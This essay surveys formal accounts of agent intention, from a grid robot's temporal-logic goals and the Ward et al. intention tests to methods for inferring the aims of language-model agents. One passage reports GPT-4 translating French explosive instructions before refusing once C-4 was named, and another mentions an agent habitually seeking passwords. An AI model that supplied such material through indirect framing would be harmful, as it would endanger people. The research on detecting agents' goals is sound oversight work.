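The robot's goal is to reach yellow, where it charges, and visiting brown is a means to that goal. Staying off red is a constraint, and touching blue, the water, is an accident. The formula joins all four conditions with "and", which is symmetric, so it can't express that the robot visits brown in order to charge. The "if-then" in the drying rule doesn't express purpose either, because a robot that never charges satisfies it. A good model of the demonstrator might rule out "at least once on blue", since a robot that wanted to get wet would probably have gone to the water more directly, but this still wouldn't distinguish the means from the goal.

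### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate means from side effects by asking what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to an outcome. They describe the agent's situation with a causal model. The agent assigns probabilities to different models and circumstances, and utilities to the ways things could turn out. To find out what it intends to affect by an action, one does the following:

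1. Work out which outcomes the action would produce.
2. Hold some of them fixed and suppose that the agent does something else.
3. If the alternative is now at least as good, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would make it so, the agent intended to affect those outcomes.

In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If Louis thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of going to jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and Louis would still plant the bomb, so her death is a side effect.

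Now suppose Louis values each death at 50 and the bomb is still worth 80. Doing nothing is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are. He would stay at home if both deaths were guaranteed, but not if only one were, so he intends to affect both. This is why the definition uses the smallest sufficient set of outcomes instead of testing each outcome separately.

A second step identifies the outcome the agent intends to bring about, which is the best one it considers possible. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the outcome the surgeon intends to bring about is survival, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this can sound odd when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to.

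The result also depends on how the model divides up events. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If the model has one variable for both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the man surviving. An observer who chooses atomic propositions for a formula faces the same kind of decision.

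### The reasons that agents act

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of a guaranteed outcome but object to choosing the best possible one. Their example is an algorithm whose goal is to recommend videos that keep the user watching. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep but doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though it chose its recommendations to bring about ordinary watching.

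Ward and colleagues therefore define intention separately for each setting, meaning each way that chance and other outside circumstances could turn out. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and U its total utility. Let Y be a set of variables, and let W specify the settings in which each of them is guaranteed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if the outcome's variable belongs to some Y, W guarantees that variable in this setting, and

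E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W to its values under π]

where E stands for the expected value. In addition, the inequality must fail for any smaller choice of Y or W. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes came about anyway. All the probabilities and causal relations are those the agent believes in. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intends an outcome under this definition unless, according to its own model, its decision is a cause of that outcome.

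The definition is also said to cover commitment, because a policy determines the agent's later decisions. This commitment is weaker than the kind Bratman describes, because a policy already prescribes an action for every situation and so leaves no partial plan to fill in and no decision to reconsider.

#### Applying the definition to the robot

Suppose a dry robot gains 10 units for charging, loses 20 for touching lava and loses 1 for each move. The route around the lava takes six moves and is worth 10 − 6 = 4, while the route across it takes two moves and is worth 10 − 20 − 2 = −12. Standing still is worth 0, so the robot goes around. The table shows what each alternative would be worth if an outcome were guaranteed.

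| Guaranteed outcome | Crossing the lava | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | 0 |
| Robot stays off lava | 8 | 0 |
| Robot charges | −12 | 10 |

Staying off lava is intended because crossing it would be worth 8, which is more than 4, if something protected the robot. Charging is intended because the robot would prefer to stand still if it were going to be charged anyway. Identifying each intention requires comparing the robot's route with a different alternative, so the result depends on which alternatives the definition considers. An observer who compared the route only with crossing the lava would conclude that the robot didn't intend to charge.

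Suppose the wind has blown the robot onto a blue tile, and charging while wet is worth nothing. Going to the charger by way of a brown tile takes four moves and is worth 6, while going straight there takes two moves and is worth −2. If a visit to brown were guaranteed, the robot would be dry and going straight would be worth 8, so it intends to visit brown. Guaranteeing a visit to blue changes nothing, since the robot has already been there. If the robot leaves a wet mark on the brown tile, guaranteeing the mark doesn't improve the direct route either. The definition therefore classifies the visit to brown as a means, the visit to blue as an accident and the mark as a side effect, which the formula could not do.

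These results depend on having the right utilities. If the observer uses her inferred formula as the robot's utility, and the formula wrongly requires a visit to blue, the definition can also make that visit look intended.

#### Testing intentions from the outside

The observer usually knows neither the robot's utilities nor its beliefs. For such cases, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural definition. They represent an agent as a function Γ that takes a version of the environment, M, and returns the policy the agent would follow there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy:

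Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in the settings W)

Again, Y and W must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to the environment and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. Without the second condition, an agent could keep its old policy out of indifference after the outcome was guaranteed, and would seem never to have intended the outcome.

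Someone could dry the robot by hand after it slips into the water. If it then goes straight to the charger, it was visiting brown tiles to get dry. If it still visits a brown tile, its rule may require one whether or not it is wet. Going straight to the charger breaks the drying rule, but only because the rule uses colours as a stand-in for wetness.

This test requires the observer to intervene. In the experiments on inferring formulas, she had only a model of the environment and a few demonstrations. She could calculate what a robot with a given goal would do, but she couldn't dry this robot to see what it did next.

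### When beliefs are false

In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. She can no longer do what she intends, yet the intention still explains why she is walking down this street. This is a problem for philosophers who, following Anscombe, hold that to intend something is just to be on the way to doing it, because it is hard to see how she can be on the way to doing something that is now impossible. On their view, intentions are much closer to observable behaviour than on the more common view that an intention is a mental state.

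An observer with an accurate map would probably reject "walks home by the shortest route", because someone with that goal would have turned the other way. The subjective definition avoids this mistake by using the walker's own map. The behavioural definition still makes it, because it includes only outcomes that the agent's policy produces, and the walker doesn't take the shortest route.

A path can also satisfy a condition without the agent carrying out an intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and also Ward and colleagues, discuss a man on his way to murder his uncle who is so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted the condition "the uncle is dead" to be true, and now it is, but he didn't intend to kill anyone with the car. Someone who intends to skip breakfast and then forgets about breakfast also gets what he intended,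 but not by acting on the intention.

### Experiments with a game and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Lauro Langosco and others had found that agents trained this way continue to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else. When Ward and colleagues placed the coin in front of such an agent, its policy didn't change. Agents trained with coins in many different places changed course and collected the coin. Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get the coin and the first kind did not.

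This only approximates the definition, since moving a coin closer doesn't guarantee that the agent will get it. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every relevant set of outcomes isn't feasible. For the first kind of agent, they can show only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason to run to the end.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They wrote a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. In one prompt, a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told him to seek emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention.

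In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana first. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which shows that it did not stop for just any fruit. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had, so the definition counts "monkey" as an intended means.

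The last test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, much as the driver didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case teaching him might have been intentional.

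The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A prompt that named C-4 without claiming that the user knew how to make it would help separate the effects of these two changes. If GPT-4 also refused that request, its refusal in the original test would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

Ward and colleagues report individual exchanges without success rates or numbers of trials, so the exchanges show how to apply the definition but not how reliably it works. The exchanges also do not establish that GPT-4 meets the conditions under which the two definitions agree. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to meet these conditions approximately, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

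### The intentional stance

The behavioural definition is very broad. A thermostat turns the heating off if something else keeps the room warm, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept this, but say that the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to attribute intentions to it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the intentional stance as treating something as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system really has those beliefs and desires. Applied to intentions, this view would make the observer's formula a genuine intention of the robot if the formula, combined with suitable beliefs, predicted what the robot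 does.

One objection is that prediction can't separate a goal from a habit. In the standard CoinRun levels, "the agent wants the coin" and "the agent always runs to the right" predict the same behaviour. A robot might likewise be programmed to go to brown after every contact with blue, with no connection to charging. On familiar grids, it would behave just like a robot that dries itself in order to charge safely.

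Dennett's defenders can reply that the predictions must also hold in new situations. Moving the coin shows that "it wants the coin" was a poor prediction, and drying the robot by hand would expose the fixed instruction. This is a good answer for simple habits, but a programmer could add another instruction for a robot that has been dried by hand, and one more for each further test, until the habits matched the goal in every situation anyone thought to try.

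Bratman's account offers another way to tell them apart, based on how the robot arrives at its behaviour. Someone could inspect the robot's software to see whether it keeps a goal, searches for ways to achieve it and rejects options that conflict with it, or only looks up the next move in a list. For Dennett, the answer would matter only if it helped to predict what the robot does next.

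## Conveying an intention and correcting a misreading

An observer who can't inspect an agent's software may still be able to ask the agent about its goal, and a cooperative agent can act in ways that make its goal easier to infer. Jha and Rushby wanted Alice and Bob to notice when one has misread the other and to correct the mistake.

### The exchange between Alice and Bob

In Jha and Rushby's scenario, Bob demonstrates a task on the coloured grid, but none of his paths touches a blue or brown tile. The exchange then goes like this:

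1. Alice infers the basic task: always off red and at least once on yellow.
2. She looks for rival goals that explain the paths almost as well. The rival in the example adds "at least once on blue".
3. She acts out the rival by walking through the water and on to the charger without drying off.
4. Bob runs the inference method on her paths and discovers what she has inferred.
5. He gives more demonstrations, including some that cross the water, to exclude the rival.
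6. They continue until Alice has inferred the full task, including the drying rule, and every other candidate is far behind.

To find rivals, Alice uses what Jha and Rushby call a divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable one candidate is than another, given the demonstrations:

D(φ, φ′) = ln P(φ) − ln P(φ′)

If all candidates are equally probable beforehand, this is the difference between their scores. Jha and Rushby leave the number of demonstrations, n, out of their scores. This doesn't change the candidates' ranking, but without n Alice can't tell how sure to be. A difference of 0.3 per demonstration gives odds of 1.3 to 1 after one demonstration and 20 to 1 after ten.

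The divergence D measures how evenly the evidence is balanced between two conditions, not how different their meanings are. Suppose the grid has as many blue tiles as brown ones, in mirrored positions, and Bob's paths touch neither. "Never touch blue" and "never touch brown" then have a divergence of zero, although one forbids getting wet and the other forbids drying off.

Goals with nearly the same meaning can also be far apart. Suppose a robot moving at random reaches the charger within nine moves in 5 per cent of runs and within eight in 4.5 per cent. If one of five demonstrations takes nine moves and the rest take fewer, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of the longer deadline. Alice can therefore tell from a low divergence that she should ask a question, but not which one. To choose the question, she needs a path that satisfies one goal but not the other.

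Jha and Rushby assume that Alice and Bob share one inference method, so each can run it to work out what the other has concluded. If Alice preferred short formulas and Bob didn't know this, he would misjudge what she had learned from his paths and might correct a mistake she hadn't made. Jha and Rushby leave agents with different background knowledge for later work. They also report no measurements of the exchange, such as how many rounds it takes or how often it ends with the right goal.

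### Checking the example

The example doesn't work with Jha and Rushby's formula, which gives zero probability to any goal that the demonstrator achieves less often than random action does. The rival goal requires a visit to blue, and none of Bob's paths visits blue. A robot acting at random would sometimes do so, so Alice would discard the rival.

The basic task wouldn't rank first either. A robot that never gets wet can't break the drying rule, so the full task also fits all of Bob's paths. The full task is narrower than the basic task, and a narrower goal never scores lower than a broader one that fits the same demonstrations. The full task must be among Alice's candidates, because she infers it at the end.

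The table shows how five demonstrations would affect several candidates. The random satisfaction rates are invented, but the order of the first four rows is fixed because each of these conditions implies the one above it.

| Added to the basic task | Demonstrations that fit | Random satisfaction rate | Odds compared with the basic task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 5 | 4% | Even |
| The drying rule | 5 of 5 | 3% | 4 to 1 in favour |
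| Never touch blue | 5 of 5 | 2% | 32 to 1 in favour |
| Never touch blue or brown | 5 of 5 | 1% | 1,024 to 1 in favour |
| Touch blue at least once | 0 of 5 | 2% | Zero probability |

The grammar that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used in 2018 can express all of these additions. With that grammar, Alice would start out believing that Bob must avoid water and drying tiles, nearly the opposite of the rival in the example.

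The scenario also changes Bob's goal halfway through. Jha and Rushby first say he intends the basic task, but the exchange ends when Alice infers the full task. If Bob wanted only the basic task, Alice's walk from the water to the charger would be acceptable, and his extra demonstrations, in which he dries off first, would teach her a rule he doesn't have.

A preference for simple goals partly fixes this. At four bits per symbol, "and never touch blue" adds 16 bits, which makes the longer goal 65,536 times less probable than the basic task before any demonstrations. Five demonstrations favor the longer goal by only a factor of 32, so the basic task is still about 2,000 times more probable. The drying rule adds 44 bits and is even less probable. Alice's first guess is then the one that Jha and Rushby describe.

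But if a competing condition has zero probability, no prior can raise it. The basic task also stays ahead only while there are few demonstrations. Each new path on dry land favours "never touch blue or brown" by a factor of four, and after 15 of them that condition overtakes the basic task, even though Alice still has no evidence about whether Bob minds charging while wet.

### Rebuilding the exchange

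The exchange can work if Alice picks rival guesses that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Suppose Bob wants the full task and Alice first guesses the basic task. Her rival guesses are the full task and "never touch blue", and two paths are enough to tell all three apart.

| Path | Basic task | Full task | Basic task, never touching blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, yellow | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
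| blue, brown, yellow | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

Alice acts out the path from blue to yellow, and Bob rejects it, which rules out the basic task. She then acts out the path that includes brown, and Bob accepts it, which leaves only the full task. If he had accepted the first path, that would have ruled out both rival tasks at once.

This is so quick only if Bob can answer yes or no. If he could reply only with more demonstrations, a path through blue, brown and yellow would rule out "never touch blue" but satisfy both of the other goals. With the 2018 score and the rates in the table, each successful demonstration favours the full task over the basic task by only 4 to 3, wherever the path goes. Alice would need more than a hundred such demonstrations to overcome the 44 bits that the drying rule adds. The later causal model should need fewer, because it counts the detour itself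 as evidence.

Acting out a question can also be a bad idea. To find out whether Bob allows her to enter lava, Alice would have to walk into it. She could show him a simulated path instead, as long as he understands that she is asking and not announcing a plan.

### Questions about temporal goals

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) tested a procedure much like this one. Their learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the teacher's answers so far. It compares its current guess with another candidate, finds a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking.

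In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the learner's guess allows two pickups followed by a single delivery. The teacher rejects that trace, and the learner replaces its guess with the correct alternative.

Roy and Huang used 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where it could ask only about feasible sequences. Each formula had five runs, all starting with ten labelled traces. When the learner compared its guess with all the rivals, it found the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 6.2 further questions when sequences were unrestricted and 2.5 in the simulated environments, even though some runs started with millions of candidates.

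The choice of rivals mattered much more when the learner looked at only three per round. With unrestricted sequences, it succeeded in 64 of 100 runs when it chose the three that behaved most like its current guess, and in all 100 when it chose the three that behaved least like it. The closest rivals were often the same goal written differently, so the learner found nothing to ask and stopped too soon. Roy and Huang measured closeness by how often two formulas disagree on sample traces. Unlike Alice's divergence, this compares the formulas' meanings. But Alice could get stuck in the same way, because two formulas with the same meaning always have the same score.

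Some differences between formulas can't show up in a given environment. In the taxi service, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every feasible trace because a taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up, so confusing them is harmless until the environment changes. Random testing also often misses the differences that do matter. When the three-rival learner ended with a wrong formula in an environment, 300 random tests exposed the mistake in only 21 of 135 cases.

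The teacher can also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints that narrowed the search reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. When the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, success fell to between 54 and 74 per cent, even though it compared all the remaining rivals. Wrong hints did not cause this drop when they affected only the order in which it considered rivals. An observer who hears Bob describe his goal should therefore probably use the description to decide what to ask first, not to rule anything out.

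In all these experiments, a simulated teacher labelled every trace correctly, and the learner was given the size of the target to within one symbol. The largest targets had seven symbols, while the drying rule has nine by the same count. When Roy and Huang tried a size limit of nine on a smaller target, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot learned from demonstrations and then performed the version of the task whose acceptability it was least sure about. A human teacher judged the performance, and the robot updated its beliefs.

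Suppose the robot is 70 per cent sure that it only has to put out a bowl and 30 per cent sure that a plate must come before the bowl. If nobody is there to ask, it should put out the plate first, which satisfies both versions. If a teacher is watching, it can put out the bowl alone, because a rejection would show that the plate has to come first.

In simulation, this method got at least as close to the teacher's specification as learning from demonstrations alone. Shah and colleagues then had people teach a real robot to set a dinner table, either in person or by operating it remotely. The average similarity between the robot's beliefs and the correct specification was 0.86, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. The method assumes that the teacher's judgements are always right, but someone who has to assess one table after another may make mistakes.

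Even a perfect teacher can't convey every goal through examples. Suppose Bob wants Alice to reach the charger eventually, with no deadline. If he shows her a path of 50 moves, she can rule out any deadline below 50, but a deadline of 60 still fits. However many examples he gives, some longer deadline will fit them all. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that in most fragments of temporal logic, some formulas have no finite set of finite examples that excludes every alternative.

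Limiting the length of traces or the size of formulas removes the difficulty, because only finitely many distinct goals remain. Another remedy is to use patterns as examples. The pattern "any number of plain tiles, then yellow" covers infinitely many paths and rules out every deadline. For one family of formulas, ten Cate and colleagues prove that a finite set of such patterns is always enough.

### Moving so that others can tell

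Bob can also make his goal clearer without waiting for a question. Researchers in robotics distinguish predictable motion, which is what people expect when they already know the goal, from legible motion, which helps them work out the goal early. Anca Dragan and colleagues formalised the difference. Their observer assumes that agents avoid wasted effort and judges a goal by

P(path so far | goal) ∝ e^(−extra cost)

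The extra cost is the cost of the agent's path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from where it is now, minus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses path length as the cost. A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on early moments.

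Suppose the charger is three tiles east and five north of the robot, and the loading bay is three tiles west and five north. Each is eight moves away. If the robot goes north first, an observer who considers both destinations equally likely still gives the charger a 50 per cent probability until the robot turns. If it goes east first, that move would add two moves to a trip to the loading bay, so the probability of the charger rises to 88 per cent. After two moves east, it is 98 per cent. Both routes to the charger take eight moves, so the legible route is no longer than the other. In open space, a robot usually has to exaggerate its path and travel further to make its goal clear early.

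Studies with people support the idea. According to *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), one study found that people collaborated more fluidly with a robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and others in which it drew more informative feedback from people. Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that first projects the robot's path onto the plane the observer sees, because a curve that is obvious from above may be invisible from the front.

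The basic measure helps people guess which of several places a robot is going to, but it doesn't directly cover conditions such as the drying rule. Someone who wants to convey that rule has to get wet on purpose and then dry off. In *Showing versus Doing*, from 2016, Mark Ho and colleagues found that people do something similar. They asked some participants to carry out a task on a grid of coloured tiles and others to show somebody how the task worked. Those showing the task often took a less direct route to reveal which colours were safe, although a more direct one would have earned as much.

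Such a demonstration can mislead an observer who doesn't know it is meant to teach. If Alice assumes that Bob is just doing the task efficiently, his deliberate walk through the water may convince her that he has to get wet. She can learn what to do about water from the same walk if she knows that he is teaching. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' formula doesn't account for teaching, because it models someone who is only carrying out the task. They leave open which set of demonstrations a teacher should choose.

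*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from 2016, treats both sides of the exchange as one problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may do best by acting less efficiently for a while to teach the robot, and the robot may do best by acting in ways that help it learn. Their game uses numerical rewards, so teaching and asking are not unique to the logical approach. Jha and Rushby's contribution is to make the message a logical condition, which a solver can compare with rival conditions.

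### Whether people understand the formulas

If Alice is a person, Bob might skip the demonstrations and give her his formula. Researchers often justify temporal logic by saying that people can read it, but the evidence that they can is weak.

Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) once attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then studied how people understand the logic, using four rounds of surveys with students and researchers. In the last three rounds, participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

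| Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the drying rule, this would remove the H at the front, so the rule would apply only to the last step. A robot could charge while wet, then roll onto a plain tile and still satisfy the formula. Someone who knows the rule's intended meaning could easily overlook the missing letter.

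Many participants also misread "until". In the logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 gave at least one translation that left out this requirement. Some students also reasonably took the English phrase "Blue will turn on" in a question to mean that the blue light was off at first, which the researchers had not intended.

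Checking whether a goal is safe seems even harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 adults the rules of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and a series of specifications for the blue team's plans, written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time intervals. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. If not, they had to say whether it allowed some losing plans or no plan at all.

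Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly accepting a specification is the worse kind of mistake in safety work, because it lets dangerous specifications through.

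Each question presented the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and every participant saw all three formats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, though participants preferred the text. The text was a symbol-by-symbol translation of the formula, so a freer explanation might have worked better.

People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and the 13 most experienced participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research on the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none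 had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

These studies are evidence against assuming that a person can reason about a formula because a solver can. Jha and Rushby's argument is stronger for communication between two machines than between a machine and a person. The studies don't show that numerical rewards are any easier to understand, because no participant had to read one.

The results also suggest how a machine should consult people. Siu and colleagues compared their findings with Greenman and colleagues' data and found that people did better when they only had to judge whether a single trace satisfied a formula. The two groups of participants had different training, so the comparison is rough, but it supports asking people about single traces. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications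 instead of approving one.

An existing tool called STL Debugger takes a formula the user has written and generates a signal that satisfies it, which may be one the user never meant to allow. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its researchers found the tool useful for writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations, even though they had backgrounds in logic, but this was their own experience and they did not test it in a controlled study.

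Translation in the other direction, from a person's words to a formula, has a longer history. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) mentions structured English, graphical interfaces and, more recently, language models, including some work that offers guarantees about the translation. Even a faithful translation omits any rule the speaker forgot to mention. After hearing "avoid the lava and get to the charger", Alice should therefore reply with a path from the water to the charger and ask whether it is acceptable.

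### From knowing a goal to sharing it

Jha and Rushby's larger subject is shared intentionality, a term they take from a 2005 paper by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues. That paper argues that great apes understand the basics of what others are trying to do, but do not take part in activities with joint goals as people do. On this account, people also have a motivation to share goals and attention, and ways of representing an activity as something "we" are doing. If this is right, Alice could learn exactly what Bob wants from their exchange and still lack the shared intentionality that Jha and Rushby hope to build.

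Bratman later extended his theory of plans to people who act together. Roughly, two people share an intention to move a crate if each intends that they move it together, each intends this partly because of the other's intention, and their detailed plans fit together. All of this must be common knowledge between them. If the forklift driver plans to take the crate through the left door and her colleague plans to take it through the right, they have the same goal, but their plans don't yet fit together.

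Logical conditions help with part of this, because a solver can check whether "through the left door" and "through the right door" can both be true of one crate, and can look for a plan that satisfies everything else the two people want. The exchange also provides some openness, since Bob finds out what Alice has inferred and she can see him respond. But Alice doesn't adopt a goal by acting it out to ask about it. A shared intention would require her to form an intention of her own that Bob could rely on.

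The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that even matching intentions are not enough for two people to be acting together. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. If one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to object, but a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not be. Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment, which the two walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. A colleague who has watched the driver struggle with the crate may know her goal and even give the crate a push, but she has no grounds for complaint when he goes to lunch unless they have agreed to move it together.

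## Reading the aims of trained AI agents

On the coloured grid, the researchers knew how the floor worked, which facts mattered and what a robot acting at random would do. An observer of an agent built on a large language model usually knows none of this. Such an agent writes text, including commands that ordinary software carries out, such as opening a web page or editing a file. The commands and their results form a trace, so the definition of a specification still applies, but inferring the specification is much harder.

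### What the observer is missing

The inference methods need a model of the environment. A researcher can write one for an environment of 64 tiles, but not for the open internet, where pages change and other people respond. One substitute is a sandbox, a closed copy of a computer system that she can restart at will to estimate how often a condition comes true by chance. But if the condition never comes true in 1,000 random runs, she can be 95 per cent confident only that its random satisfaction rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the score depends heavily on which it is.

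She also needs atomic propositions. A sensor can detect a red tile, but whether a command is "within the authorised scope" depends on what the user asked for, who owns the system and whether a later message counts as permission. Another AI model could judge this. *Intent‑Based Reward Inference for Value‑Aligned Reinforcement Learning* uses a vision–language model to interpret goals stated in words, but to train agents rather than discover their aims.

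Such a judge will make mistakes, and a single false alarm is enough to make an "always so far" condition fail. If the judge wrongly flags one step in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a run with no real violations has a 37 per cent chance of passing if it lasts 1,000 steps, and a chance below 1 per cent if it lasts 5,000.

The random baseline fails more completely. If a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it writes a particular ten-token command with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Random text therefore almost never satisfies a condition that requires such a command, and an agent that does satisfy it looks strongly purposeful. This applies to finishing the task, but also to leaving a temporary file behind. If leaving the file requires a twenty-token command and finishing the task requires a ten-token one, leaving the file looks like the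 more important goal. Prohibitions have the opposite problem. Random text almost never deletes a database, so an agent that takes care not to delete one scores about the same as the baseline.

### Comparing a model with itself

A better baseline is the same model without the goal. The 2018 formula still works if q is the rate at which this comparison model satisfies the candidate. The observer then assumes that the agent behaves differently from the comparison model only as much as the agent's success rate requires.

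Suppose we run an agent with and without a request to repair a program. It leaves a temporary file in 95 per cent of runs either way. The program passes its tests in 90 per cent of runs with the request and 1 per cent without it. Over ten runs, "leaves a temporary file" scores zero, while "passes the tests" scores about 38.

A model still has tendencies from its training when it has no request. If it always looks for passwords, whatever anyone asks, this habit appears in the rates both with and without the request, and cancels out. To find such a habit, the observer could compare the model with an earlier version from before the training she suspects.

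Comparing versions also offers a way to do inverse reinforcement learning on a language model. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from an earlier version. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of a response y to a given prompt is

P(y) = P₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where P₀ is the earlier version's probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

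R(y) = β · ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β · ln Z

Anyone who knows β and both sets of probabilities can therefore calculate the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. If training made one response eight times as probable and another half as probable, the first response's reward must be higher by β · ln 16, or about 2.8β.

The equation also provides a test for logical conditions. If the reward was 1 for satisfying a specification and 0 for violating it, training must have multiplied the probability of every satisfying response to a prompt by the same factor. If the factors differ widely, the reward was not that specification.

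In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and outsiders often can't read the probabilities. The calculation also recovers what training rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue, as it did for the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

An agent's goal is harder to infer from behaviour alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that an observer who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal by experiment, but only if the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal into new environments without error. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

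### Intention-aware policy graphs

A policy graph replaces the model of the environment with a record of what happened while someone watched. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, use such graphs to attribute intentions to agents whose software an observer can't inspect. They developed the method further in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025). It works as follows:

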